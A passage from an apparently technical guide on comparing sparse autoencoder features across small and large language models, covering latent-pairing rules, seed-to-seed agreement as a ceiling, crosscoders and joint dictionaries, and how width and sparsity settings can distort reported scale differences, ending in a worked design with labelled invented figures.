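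Many-to-one pairing avoids this limit, but without a minimum correlation it accepts weak matches, because every latent has a strongest correlation, however low. A better check for an unmatched latent is whether a few latents together predict it. In the example, the summed activations of the algebra, geometry and statistics latents correlate perfectly with the mathematics latent.

The choice of pairing rule matters less when both dictionaries have the same width and come from the same model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on such dictionaries using cosine similarity, and the sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

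### Comparing the arrangement of matched latents

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents by correlation, then tested whether the paired latents' directions are arranged similarly in the two models. They used two measures that work when the models' hidden sizes differ.

Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) starts with one table of directions per model, arranged so that matched features occupy the same row in both tables. It discards minor variation in each table, then searches for weighted sums of one table's columns that correlate across rows with weighted sums of the other's. The score is the average of the best correlations, and it equals 1 if one set of directions is a rotated copy of the other.

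Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between feature directions in one model with the corresponding distances in another. Suppose that in the small model, Monday is 0.5 from Tuesday and 1.3 from whale, and Tuesday is 1.4 from whale. In the large model, the same distances are 0.7, 1.2 and 1.3. The order is the same, so the RSA score, which is the rank correlation, is 1. In practice, most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles, so most distances are nearly equal and small errors can reorder them. This should be worse in larger models, where random directions are closer to right angles.

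Lan and colleagues used dictionaries of equal width for their main comparisons across sizes, with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M and 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Between layer 11 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 when the same latents were paired at random. A linear map can therefore align much of the two sets of latents, but the distances between latents in one model agree only weakly with those in the other. Middle layers were the most similar in both families.

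Groups of latents for related words also matched. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, SVCCA was 0.65 for 126 pairs of calendar latents and 0.83 for 24 pairs of emotion latents. Smaller groups score higher by chance, though. Random pairing gave 0.07 for the calendar group and 0.15 for the emotion group.

These scores cover only part of each dictionary, because Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top word in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. For the two Pythia layers above, the one-to-one filter reduced the number of pairs from 8,170 to 4,796, or 15% of the dictionary. In most comparisons, about 20% remained.

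The filters also change the similarity score. Removing the many-to-one pairs raised SVCCA between layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M from 0.03 to 0.35. One-to-one pairing can therefore raise the score while reducing the share of latents matched, so the score is hard to interpret without that share.

In an appendix, Lan and colleagues varied the SAE widths, comparing 16,000 latents on Pythia-70M with 24,000 on Pythia-160M, then 32,000 with 49,000. They saw no noticeable trend, but this is weak evidence that width doesn't matter. The two SAEs in each comparison had the same expansion factor (32 in the first, 64 in the second), so the ratio of their widths never changed. The SAEs were also trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the ones in the main comparison. Only about 2% to 4% of feature pairs passed the filters in these experiments, so the results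 could not have shown a trend in the rest of the dictionary.

They also compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 32,000 latents, and of 32,000 and 64,000, on Pythia-70M alone. They again found no trend and kept under 4% of pairs.

### Two dictionaries for one model already disagree

A cross-model score of 40% sounds low, but it has to be judged against how well two SAEs trained on the same model match.

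In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Paulo and Belrose matched latents between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once with encoder weights and once with decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

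Across nine SAEs trained with different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared latents were still interpretable, so a single training run misses features that another would learn.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs and 10% in at most 5%. The latents that rarely reappeared fired less often, mostly on word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions.

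The 75% and the 42% aren't directly comparable, because the models, sites, widths and matching rules all differ. But both studies found that agreement depends on the SAE's settings:

- Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as width or $k$ rose and increased with longer training.
- In the GPT-2 dictionaries, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 reduced the share of latents that almost always reappeared from 62% to 50%.
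- SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs in both studies. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they reconstructed activations less well at similar sparsity.

The rules for choosing width and sparsity affect how well dictionaries can match. Using the same expansion factor for both models gives the larger model a wider dictionary, which will probably be less reproducible. Its latents would then match the smaller model's latents less often, even if the two models had the same features.

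Some of the disagreement, including the part that massive activations cause, is in how SAEs divide up a region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs cover nearly the same low-dimensional subspace, although their individual directions differ. On artificial data with 20 features confined to a plane, SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features. A latent in a larger model could be unmatched for the same reason, so its absence from the smaller model's dictionary doesn't show that the smaller model lacks the information.

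Comparing whole sets of active latents needs even more care than pairing latents one by one. Bolik and colleagues found that adding adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun. Because a small change in wording can change much of the set, both models have to process identical text. The finding comes from a single SAE, so it doesn't measure disagreement between dictionaries. The same set comparison between SAEs trained with two different seeds should serve as the reference.

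### Correcting a cross-model score

The agreement between two seeds is a practical ceiling for the agreement between two models. If $S_{sl}$ is the score between the small and the large model, and $S_{ss}$ and $S_{ll}$ are the scores between two seeds on each model, then a simple corrected score is

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S_{sl}}{\sqrt{S_{ss}\,S_{ll}}}$$

The denominator is the geometric mean of the two ceilings. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a researcher matches Gemma 3 270M with two larger models.

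| Models compared | Same-model score, 270M | Same-model score, larger model | Ceiling | Cross-model score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M and 4B | 64% | 49% | 56% | 42% | 75% |
| 270M and 27B | 64% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 75% |

After the correction, the two comparisons have equal scores. The 27B model's less reproducible dictionary accounts for the whole drop in the raw scores, which could otherwise be read as features becoming less similar as models grow.

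The same-model scores have to come from the same procedure as the cross-model score, with the same text, correlation threshold, pairing rule, width, L0 and training budget. The 42% that Paulo and Belrose report can't serve as a ceiling for an activation-based comparison, because it is based on cosine similarity. Lan and colleagues found an SVCCA of 0.376, averaged over layers, between SAEs trained with two seeds on Pythia-70M. This can't serve as a ceiling for their Gemma result either, because those SAEs had little training and the score between two different Gemma models is 0.70, almost twice as high.

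Published suites include few of the necessary pairs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat runs for only one combination of width and L0.

If the two dictionaries differ in width, the researcher needs a second seed and also needs to match dictionaries of the two widths to each other within each model, to account for the latents that only the wider dictionary has.

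The correction magnifies errors in the raw score. With a ceiling of 40%, an error of 3 percentage points becomes 7.5 points. The formula also assumes that the features a training run missed would have matched across models as often as the ones it found. The GPT-2 results make this doubtful, since the latents that vary between seeds are rarer and more tied to spelling. A researcher should therefore report the raw score and both ceilings next to the corrected score, and also a score for randomly shuffled pairs if chance agreement isn't close to zero.

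### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder avoids pairing altogether. It is an SAE with one list of latents and a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ into one set of latent activations, from which it reconstructs both. Leaving out the offsets,

$$f = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^A x^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B x^B\right)\right)$$

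$$\text{loss} = \|x^A - W_{\text{dec}}^A f\|_2^2 + \|x^B - W_{\text{dec}}^B f\|_2^2$$

where $\sigma$ keeps only the largest entries, as in BatchTopK. Each latent $i$ has a direction $d_i^A$ in one model and $d_i^B$ in the other, and these can have different lengths and numbers of entries. Researchers class a latent as shared or specific by its relative decoder norm:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|_2}{\|d_i^A\|_2 + \|d_i^B\|_2}$$

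A value near 1 means the latent reconstructs only model A, a value near 0 means it reconstructs only model B, and a value near 0.5 means both models use it about equally. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the same measure to follow features as a single model trains.

The scale of the activations affects this ratio. If model B's activations are three times as long as model A's, a perfectly shared latent gets a value of 0.25. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) normalizes both models' activations before training and then fits the cutoffs between shared and specific latents to the data, which is safer than fixing them in advance.

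Universal SAEs train a joint dictionary differently. According to *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), one randomly chosen model encodes each batch of data, and all the models' decoders must reconstruct their own models' activations from that encoding. A user can then run the dictionary on one model alone.

Joint training removes the mismatch between widths. If a mathematics feature splits into three latents, it does so for both models, which avoids having to match three latents to one. But both models share one width and one L0, so the larger model's extra features may not fit. When latents are scarce, features that both models represent have an advantage over these extra features because they reduce two reconstruction errors instead of one.

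Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this bias on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them specific to each model. Crosscoders learned the specific concepts later than the shared ones. To counter the bias, the researchers reserved part of the dictionary for each model alone. This recovered more of the specific concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, but usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that the crosscoder placed in one model's reserved part.

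When a crosscoder reserves latents for individual models, the researcher sets the number of model-specific latents, so that number can't be evidence of how much two models differ. An ordinary crosscoder doesn't provide a clear count either, because it has no sharp cutoff between shared and model-specific latents. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so they still contributed to reconstructing Qwen. A feature that both models represent, but four times as strongly in one, would have a relative norm of 0.8 and could easily be mistaken for a model-specific feature.

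Jiralerspong and Bricken check candidate model-specific latents without using the crosscoder. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to map the latent's direction into the other model, and compare how steering with that direction changes each model's output. If the effects differ, the latent is more likely to be model-specific. They say this result applies only to that particular direction, and the other model may still represent the concept.

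### When the models are reconstructed unequally

A joint dictionary can also fit one model much better than another. Ognev and colleagues trained several designs on four models with about a billion parameters each. The table shows the share of variance explained (1 minus FVU).

| Design | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
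| SharedSAE, each model used alone | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Universal SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Crosscoder | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

Gemma 3 was the easiest model to reconstruct with its own SAE and by far the hardest with the crosscoder. Because the crosscoder's dictionary describes Gemma badly, its latents alone might wrongly suggest that Gemma has few features in common with the other models. Reporting FVU for each model separately would reveal the problem.

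SharedSAE reduces the imbalance by rescaling each model's latent activations before adding them up to choose the top $k$, so that a model with large activations can't dominate the choice. In half of the training steps, it chooses the latents using only one randomly selected model's activations. When 128 latents were then chosen separately for each of the four models on the same text, about 59 were in all four sets.

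That agreement comes partly from the training, which favors using the same latents for both models. Joint dictionaries can therefore overstate how much two models share, while matching separate dictionaries tends to understate it, so using both gives a rough range.

Crosscoders have rarely been used so far to study model size. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that earlier crosscoder studies compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. They compared GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but the two also differ in developer, architecture and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) allows for models with different hidden sizes, but it compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one.

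SharedSAE suggests a more direct test. Ognev and colleagues froze a dictionary trained on three of their models and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, the fourth model's reconstruction explained 98% as much variance as its own SAE did. A researcher could train a dictionary on a 1B model, fit a new encoder and decoder for each of the 4B, 12B and 27B models in the same family, and compare each reconstruction with that of the model's own SAE at the same width and L0. If the shortfall in explained variance grew with model size, the larger models would probably be using features that the 1B dictionary lacks. Ognev and colleagues say their method is untested at larger scales. The 1B dictionary would also need to be wide enough that any features missing from it were missing from the 1B model too.

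## Testing reported scale differences against the choice of dictionary

Dictionaries can make two models look less alike than they are, and they can also exaggerate any other difference a researcher reports between a small model and a large one. Some studies give enough detail to estimate how much of the reported difference the dictionaries could explain.

### Three ways to get a difference wrong

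Suppose a researcher measures the same quantity in both models, such as the share of latents that respond to a single word. Let $R_{\text{true}}$ be the large model's value divided by the small model's when the dictionaries suit both equally well, and let $D$ be the factor by which the actual dictionaries distort that ratio. Then

$$R_{\text{reported}} = D \times R_{\text{true}}$$

For example, suppose the 0.3 power found for single-token latents in GPT-2 Small also applies to the expansion factor in other models. If the large model's expansion factor is an eighth of the small model's, then $D = 8^{-0.3} = 0.54$. The true ratios below are invented.

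| Error | True ratio | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The settings create a difference | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| The settings hide a real difference | 1.87 | 1.00 |
| The settings change the size of a real difference | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| The settings also reverse its direction | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Cho and colleagues showed that dictionary settings can create a difference. On layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, they deleted single-token latents from the activation and recorded how far the model's score for the token fell. With TopK dictionaries of 18,432 latents, the average fall was 0.152 at $k = 25$ and 0.036 at $k = 100$. If one dictionary had come from a small model and the other from a large one, this would have looked like a fourfold difference between the models in how much these latents matter. The fall was probably larger at $k = 25$ because when fewer latents can be active, each has to account for more of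 the activation. JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend between L0s of 14 and 95, so the effect of a mismatch in L0 can depend heavily on the SAE design.

Width and sparsity settings hide a difference between model sizes when they shift the measurement in the opposite direction by about the same amount. They also hide one when both dictionaries are too narrow to include the larger model's extra features.

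A reported difference of the wrong size is harder to notice, because repeating the study with the same dictionaries gives the same result. This error occurs whenever the models really differ and the dictionary settings increase or reduce the measured difference. If the settings reduce it by more than the real difference, the reported direction is wrong too.

### Single-token latents in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

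Cho and colleagues measured the fall in single-token latents from Gemma 2 2B to 9B as part of a series that also included GPT-2 Small. They classed a latent as single-token if its second-highest activation was at least 30% below its highest, and if one whole word, counting variants such as capitalised forms, accounted for at least 12 of the 20 tokens that activated it most.

The share falls by a factor of 3.1 from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B and 3.4 from 2B to 9B, but the expansion factor falls as well. The 0.3 power gives a rough correction to a common expansion factor of 32:

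$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S \times \left(\frac{32}{M/d}\right)^{0.3}$$

where $S$ is the reported share. The last column of the table assumes instead that width matters and the expansion factor doesn't.

| Model | Width | Expansion factor | Reported share | Corrected for expansion | Corrected for width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24,576 | 32 | 1.48% | 1.48% | 1.48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 7.1 | 0.47% | 0.74% | 0.53% |
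| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 4.6 | 0.14% | 0.25% | 0.16% |

Unequal expansion would explain a factor of about 1.6 in the first drop and 1.14 in the second, leaving factors of 2.0 and 2.9 unexplained. To explain all of the second drop, from 2B to 9B, the power would have to be about 2.7 instead of 0.3, so some other cause is needed.

The correction assumes that the power measured in GPT-2 also holds in Gemma. It also assumes that the expansion factor, rather than width, is the right variable. The GPT-2 dictionaries can't be used to check this because they all had the same hidden size, so width and expansion factor rose together. If only width matters, the dictionary settings explain a factor of 1.13 in the first drop and none of the second.

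Several other differences are uncontrolled. The paper lists the dictionaries' widths and activation functions but not their L0s. The GPT-2 dictionaries use ReLU and the Gemma ones use JumpReLU. GPT-2 also has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, compared with about 256,000 for Gemma 2, so the dictionaries used could give half of GPT-2's tokens their own latent but only 6% of Gemma's. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, a dictionary width and a training recipe, so the second drop is much better evidence than the first.

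The percentages for the two models also seem to have different denominators. GPT-2's 1.48% is 364 latents from all 12 layers divided by the 24,576 latents in one layer. The figure for Gemma 2 2B doesn't seem to be calculated this way, because it is smaller than the 0.50% that the paper gives for the first layer alone, and a total over all layers can't be. If the Gemma figures are averages over layers, the equivalent figure for GPT-2 is 0.12%, and the share would rise nearly fourfold from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B instead of falling threefold.

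The drop from 2B to 9B also depends on how the researchers identify single-token latents. For their deletion experiments, Cho and colleagues used a second test, which compares each latent's direction with the model's input token vectors. A latent passes if its cosine similarity with the closest token is above 0.2 and that token stands out from the second-closest more than it does for 99% of latents in the layer. Adding up the paper's counts for each layer gives 2,626 latents in the 2B model and 3,759 in the 9B model, or 0.62% and 0.55% of all latents. This is a drop by a factor of 1.13, compared with 3.4 under the first test.

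The second test could be missing part of a real decline, because it can select at most 1% of the latents in a layer. The limit at this width is 163 latents, and the highest count in any layer was 157 in both models. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the 0.3 power holds in Gemma. At layer 12 of the 2B model, it selected 0.96% of latents at a width of 16K and 1.00% at 65K. Both tests could also be right, if latents in the larger model still point towards single tokens but fire on other words as well. Until these possibilities are tested separately, the safest claim is that fewer latents in the 9B model pass the activation test at a width of 16,384.

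### When the choice of suite matters more than model size

The paper's largest difference in the share of single-token latents is between two models of similar size. By the activation test, the share is 46 times as high in Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries as in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope dictionaries. From GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 9B, it drops only about tenfold. Width can't explain the 46-fold gap, because the Llama dictionaries are twice as wide, which should raise their share.

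Cho and colleagues attribute the near-absence of these latents in Llama Scope to the conversion of its dictionaries from TopK to JumpReLU, which changed how strongly latents activate. With the test based on directions, Llama's share is 0.27%, half of Gemma's. Most of the 46-fold gap therefore comes from applying an activation test to dictionaries with different activation patterns. Adding Llama 3.1 8B to the Gemma series as another model size would mix this effect with any effect of scale.

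A comparison in the same paper reverses when the dictionary changes, although the paper doesn't present this as a result about model size. The researchers studied Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 latents and BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents from one independent developer for each model. They found single-token latents with the direction test, then deleted them. Recovery is the percentage of latents that could be deleted without more than doubling the token's rank in that layer's predictions, which suggests that other latents compensate.

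| Measure | Dictionary | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of single-token latents | Gemma Scope | 0.75% | 0.62% |
| | BatchTopK | 0.28% | 0.56% |
| Fall in the token's score, last quarter of layers | Gemma Scope | 0.043 | 0.262 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.229 | 0.182 |
| Recovery | Gemma Scope | 90.8% | 70.6% |
| | BatchTopK | 68.4% | 68.0% |

With Gemma Scope dictionaries, the larger model has a smaller share of single-token latents than the smaller model, and deleting them does six times as much damage in its late layers. With BatchTopK dictionaries, the larger model has twice the smaller model's share, deleting these latents does slightly less damage, and the 20-point gap in recovery disappears.

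The two dictionaries in each pair have the same width, so equal width didn't prevent the reversal. The BatchTopK pair is probably better controlled, because the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 3 presumably come from the second suite, which changed the training objective. Even the BatchTopK pair can't isolate the effect of model size, because the two models belong to different generations.

### Feature timescales in ten models

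A trend across ten models is harder to dismiss than a difference between two, but only if the dictionaries suit the small and large models equally well. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, report that features tend to last longer in larger models. In their SAE, each latent has a memory that carries over from one token to the next:

$$h_j(t) = \lambda_j\,h_j(t-1) + (1 - \lambda_j)\,a_j(t)$$

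Here $a_j(t)$ is latent $j$'s new activation on token $t$, and $h_j(t)$ is the value the decoder uses. Each latent has a learned persistence $\lambda_j$. A latent with a persistence of 0 behaves like one in an ordinary SAE, and one with a persistence near 1 averages over many tokens.

The median persistence was 0.125 in Pythia-160M and 0.338 in Pythia-12B. Its rank correlation with parameter count was 0.893 across the seven Pythia models and 0.927 across all ten models, which also included two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Even at the higher median, only about 4% of an activation's initial contribution remains after three tokens, compared with 0.2% at the lower one.

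All ten dictionaries had 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 20. Hidden size rises from 768 in Pythia-160M to 5,120 in Pythia-12B, so the expansion factor falls from 21 to 3.2. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between parameter count and expansion factor is about −0.96. These results therefore can't distinguish an effect of larger models from an effect of relatively smaller dictionaries.

A smaller expansion factor could raise the median persistence by changing which features get latents. Luo and colleagues found that latents with low persistence often respond to particular words or letters, while those with high persistence more often reflect broad subjects. If a large model has many more word-level features than its dictionary can hold, broad latents will make up a larger share of the dictionary. The median would then rise even if no feature lasted longer.

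The fixed $k$ could have a similar effect. It limits new activations but not the memory, which had roughly 500 nonzero entries per token in the two models that Luo and colleagues studied most closely. If 20 new latents describe a large model's activation poorly, keeping earlier ones adds information without counting toward the limit, so training might favour higher persistence.

Results from those two models fit this explanation. In Pythia-160M, the SAE explained 93% of the variance and carried over about 50% of its memory from the previous token. In Gemma 2 2B, it explained only 73% of the variance and carried over 65% to 70% of its memory. But the SAE with memory explained no more variance than an ordinary BatchTopK SAE in either model. If memory were mainly making up for missing latents, it should have improved reconstruction, especially in Gemma.

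Neither explanation has direct evidence behind it, because Luo and colleagues didn't vary width or $k$. They did check other settings on Pythia-160M:

- Five ways of initialising the persistence values gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142.
- Lengthening the training passages from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median from 0.122 to 0.151.

These changes are much smaller than the rise from 0.125 to 0.338, so the trend probably isn't an accident of initialisation or passage length.

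Testing the expansion explanation on the smallest model, Pythia-160M, would take little compute. A dictionary of about 2,460 latents would give it the same expansion factor as Pythia-12B. If its median persistence rose well above 0.125 at the same $k$, part of the published trend would probably come from dictionary size. If it stayed near 0.125, expansion would be a less likely cause, and the next step would be to raise $k$ on a large model.

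Luo and colleagues also measure persistence without using learned memory. After a latent in an ordinary SAE fires, they track how long the model's later activations stay aligned with that latent's direction. They report results for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and give a single decay rate for both on natural text. Repeating this across the ten models would show whether information lasts longer in the activations themselves, although the directions tracked would still depend on the dictionary.

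### A pattern that survived changes in width and L0

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian to test the short descriptions that language models write for latents. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other exactly, so a researcher can change the script without changing the language, wording or meaning.

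The study first compared which latents were active at the end of each sentence. It measured overlap as the number of latents active for both sentences divided by the number active for either. The averages below are for Gemma 3 27B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20.

| What differs between the two sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 |
| Wording | 0.63 |
| Language | 0.50 |
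| Script, language and wording, with the same meaning | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

Karne repeated the analysis on the same model, once with 262,144 latents and once with the large L0 setting in Gemma Scope 2. The order of the comparisons and the way each changed from layer to layer stayed the same, but all the overlaps were lower in the wider dictionary.

Feature splitting is one possible reason for the lower overlaps. Suppose two sentences each activate 20 latents and share 12, which gives an overlap of 12/28, or 0.43. In a wider dictionary, five of the shared latents split into more specific latents, and the two sentences activate different ones. The overlap falls to 7/33, or 0.21, even though the sentences and the model are the same.

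A study that gave a larger model a wider dictionary could therefore find lower overlap between languages and conclude that larger models represent meaning in a more language-specific way. Karne avoided this by using 16,384 latents and a low L0 for Gemma 3 at 1B, 12B and 27B. At all three sizes, changing the script preserved more of the active set than changing the language did, and sentences with the same meaning overlapped well above the level for unrelated ones. The overlap between unrelated sentences was nearly identical across the three models, so the measure has a similar baseline at each size. This doesn't rule out other effects of the expansion factor falling as the models get larger.

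The main pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope dictionaries, although the average overlap for script was 0.48 instead of 0.73. Karne says the order held there too. But overlap for wording stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so script and wording must have been close. The order of neighbours in the ranking is therefore less reliable than the contrast between its top and bottom.

For its main result, the study selected latents that were active for a sentence in both English and Russian and whose descriptions named a subject, such as "musical instruments". At layer 53 of the 27B model, these latents failed to fire on 7% of reworded English sentences but on 30% of Serbian ones. They failed on Serbian in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin script, compared with 1.02 times at layer 16. In the 1B and 12B models, the failure rates had the same ordering, and the gap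 between scripts also grew with depth.

The reported checks of width and L0 cover the overlaps but not the descriptions' failure rates. A wider dictionary could change those rates, since more specific latents might miss a translation more often. The gap between scripts probably depends less on the dictionary than the rates do, because both scripts are measured with the same one. A description written by a second language model gave almost the same ratio at layer 53 (1.36), but that tests the descriptions, not the dictionary.

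### Why orderings hold up better than counts and shares

In a comparison of two things within one dictionary, any distortion that affects both equally cancels out. If the dictionary halves every overlap, script still has a higher overlap than language. Comparing two models involves two dictionaries, which may not distort the measurement equally. Counts and shares are especially unreliable in these comparisons because they depend on width, and a small change in the test for inclusion can add or remove many latents.

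The choice of dictionary can change an ordering within a single model if it affects the items being ordered unequally. In Gemma 3 1B, the Gemma Scope dictionaries have 150 single-token latents at layer 8 and 135 at layer 24, while the BatchTopK dictionaries have 32 and 161 at the same layers. A claim about which layers contain the most single-token latents would therefore depend on the dictionary suite.

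The damage from deleting those latents has a more stable pattern. In both models and with both kinds of dictionary, deletion lowered the token's score more in the last quarter of layers than in the first quarter. Dividing late damage by early damage gives a contrast within each model, which can then be compared across models:

| Dictionary | Late damage divided by early damage, Gemma 3 1B | Late damage divided by early damage, Gemma 2 2B |
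|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 4.3 | 13 |
| BatchTopK | 3.3 | 30 |

Late damage was greater in the 2B model with one suite and in the 1B model with the other. With both suites, the contrast between late and early layers is greater in the 2B model, but how much greater is uncertain. The 2B model's ratio of late to early damage is about 3 times the 1B model's with Gemma Scope and about 9 times with BatchTopK. On this evidence, a researcher could report that the two models differ in how damage changes with depth, but not by how much.

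## Running and reporting a comparison: a worked design

Suppose a researcher suspects that larger language models devote more of their features to medicine, and wants to test this on Gemma 3 270M and 27B. The dictionaries in the design below exist in Gemma Scope 2, but all the results are invented.

### Stating the claim so that it can fail

"Larger models represent more medicine" doesn't specify what to count. A testable version is that the share of live latents tied to medicine is higher in the 27B model than in the 270M model, at the same relative depths in the residual stream:

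$$S = \frac{\text{live latents tied to medicine}}{\text{live latents}}$$

The researcher should define both terms before looking at any latents. One workable set of definitions is:

- The text is 50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. McDougall and colleagues used this amount to measure how often latents fire. Here, 5,000 of the passages come from medical sources.
- A latent is live if it fires in at least 20 passages.
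- A live latent is tied to medicine if at least 80% of the passages in which it fires are medical.

A latent whose firing didn't depend on subject matter would fire in medical passages about 10% of the time, so it would almost never reach 80% by chance. Counting passages instead of tokens keeps a single article about insulin from qualifying a latent.

Dividing by live latents matters when the dictionaries have different numbers of dead latents. If two dictionaries each have 65,536 latents, of which 590 are medical, both have a nominal medical share of 0.90%. But if 10,000 latents in one of them are dead, its live share is 1.06%.

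Searching published descriptions for medical terms would take less work, but the descriptions may be incomplete. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts them, has a page for a 270M latent with no description and one for a 27B latent whose description has no accuracy score. Two pages can't show how common such gaps are, but if they are more common for one model, that model's medical share will look too small. Karne also found that descriptions can fail when the same content appears in another language, so a researcher who uses them should check a sample against the text at both model sizes.

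### Choosing the dictionaries and the primary rule

Gemma Scope 2 has residual-stream dictionaries for every combination of four widths and three L0 targets at each of its four selected depths. That makes 48 dictionaries per model, or 96 for both. The same grid exists for the 1B, 4B and 12B models, and adding them would show whether a trend is steady.

The depths match only approximately, because each layer is a larger fraction of a small model. Counting the layers completed at each site gives:

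| Nominal depth | 270M layer | Actual depth | 27B layer | Actual depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 33% | 16 | 27% |
| 50% | 9 | 56% | 31 | 52% |
| 65% | 12 | 72% | 40 | 66% |
| 85% | 15 | 89% | 53 | 87% |

The gap is about 6 percentage points at the first and third depths. Layers 4 and 11 of the 270M model, at 28% and 67%, would be closer, and the suite has a few dictionaries at each. If either layer gives a very different share from the adjacent layer in the table, the researcher shouldn't rely on that depth.

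The base dictionaries are the better choice, because the instruct dictionaries for different sizes were trained on different text. Each dictionary's configuration file is also worth checking, because McDougall and colleagues' documentation for the 4B instruct dictionaries describes one folder as trained on the 270M base model, which is probably a copying error. They also trained a few SAEs further on the subject model's predictions, and these shouldn't be mixed with the ordinary ones.

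With 12 dictionaries per model at each depth, there are 144 ways to pair a small-model dictionary with a large-model one. Some pairs could show a rise even if most don't, so the researcher should choose the main pair in advance. The primary rule is equal width and L0, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 50. The suite includes dictionaries with exactly these settings, so this comparison needs no interpolation. The second rule is equal expansion factor at the same L0.

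The suite includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0, which should also influence the choice. McDougall and colleagues don't name the combination, but the researcher can find it by listing the files for the four selected depths. If it is a reasonable setting, using it for the primary comparison gives a direct estimate of random variation between seeds. This example assumes the combination is 65,536 latents at an L0 of 50.

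Finally, the researcher decides what would count as a rise. In this design, the 27B share must exceed the 270M share by more than random variation at three or more of the four depths, under both rules.

### Measuring the slopes within each model

The table gives the invented medical shares at the halfway depth, as percentages of live latents.

| L0 | Model | 16K | 65K | 262K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
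| 10 | 270M | 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 2.11 |
| | 27B | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.68 |
| 50 | 270M | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| | 27B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| 150 | 270M | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.27 | 1.66 |
| | 27B | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.48 |

Under the primary rule, the share falls from 1.06% to 0.90%, a ratio of 0.85. The 27B share is lower at every other width and L0 too. But widening the dictionary raises the share in both models, so the next step is to measure how steeply. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the shares at widths $M_1$ and $M_2$ in one model, the slope is

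$$b = \frac{\log(S_2/S_1)}{\log(M_2/M_1)}$$

At an L0 of 50, the slope from the narrowest dictionary to the widest is 0.19 in the 270M model and 0.21 in the 27B model. If many latents are dead, this formula should use live latent counts instead of nominal widths.

The slope shows how much wider the 27B dictionary would have to be for the difference to vanish:

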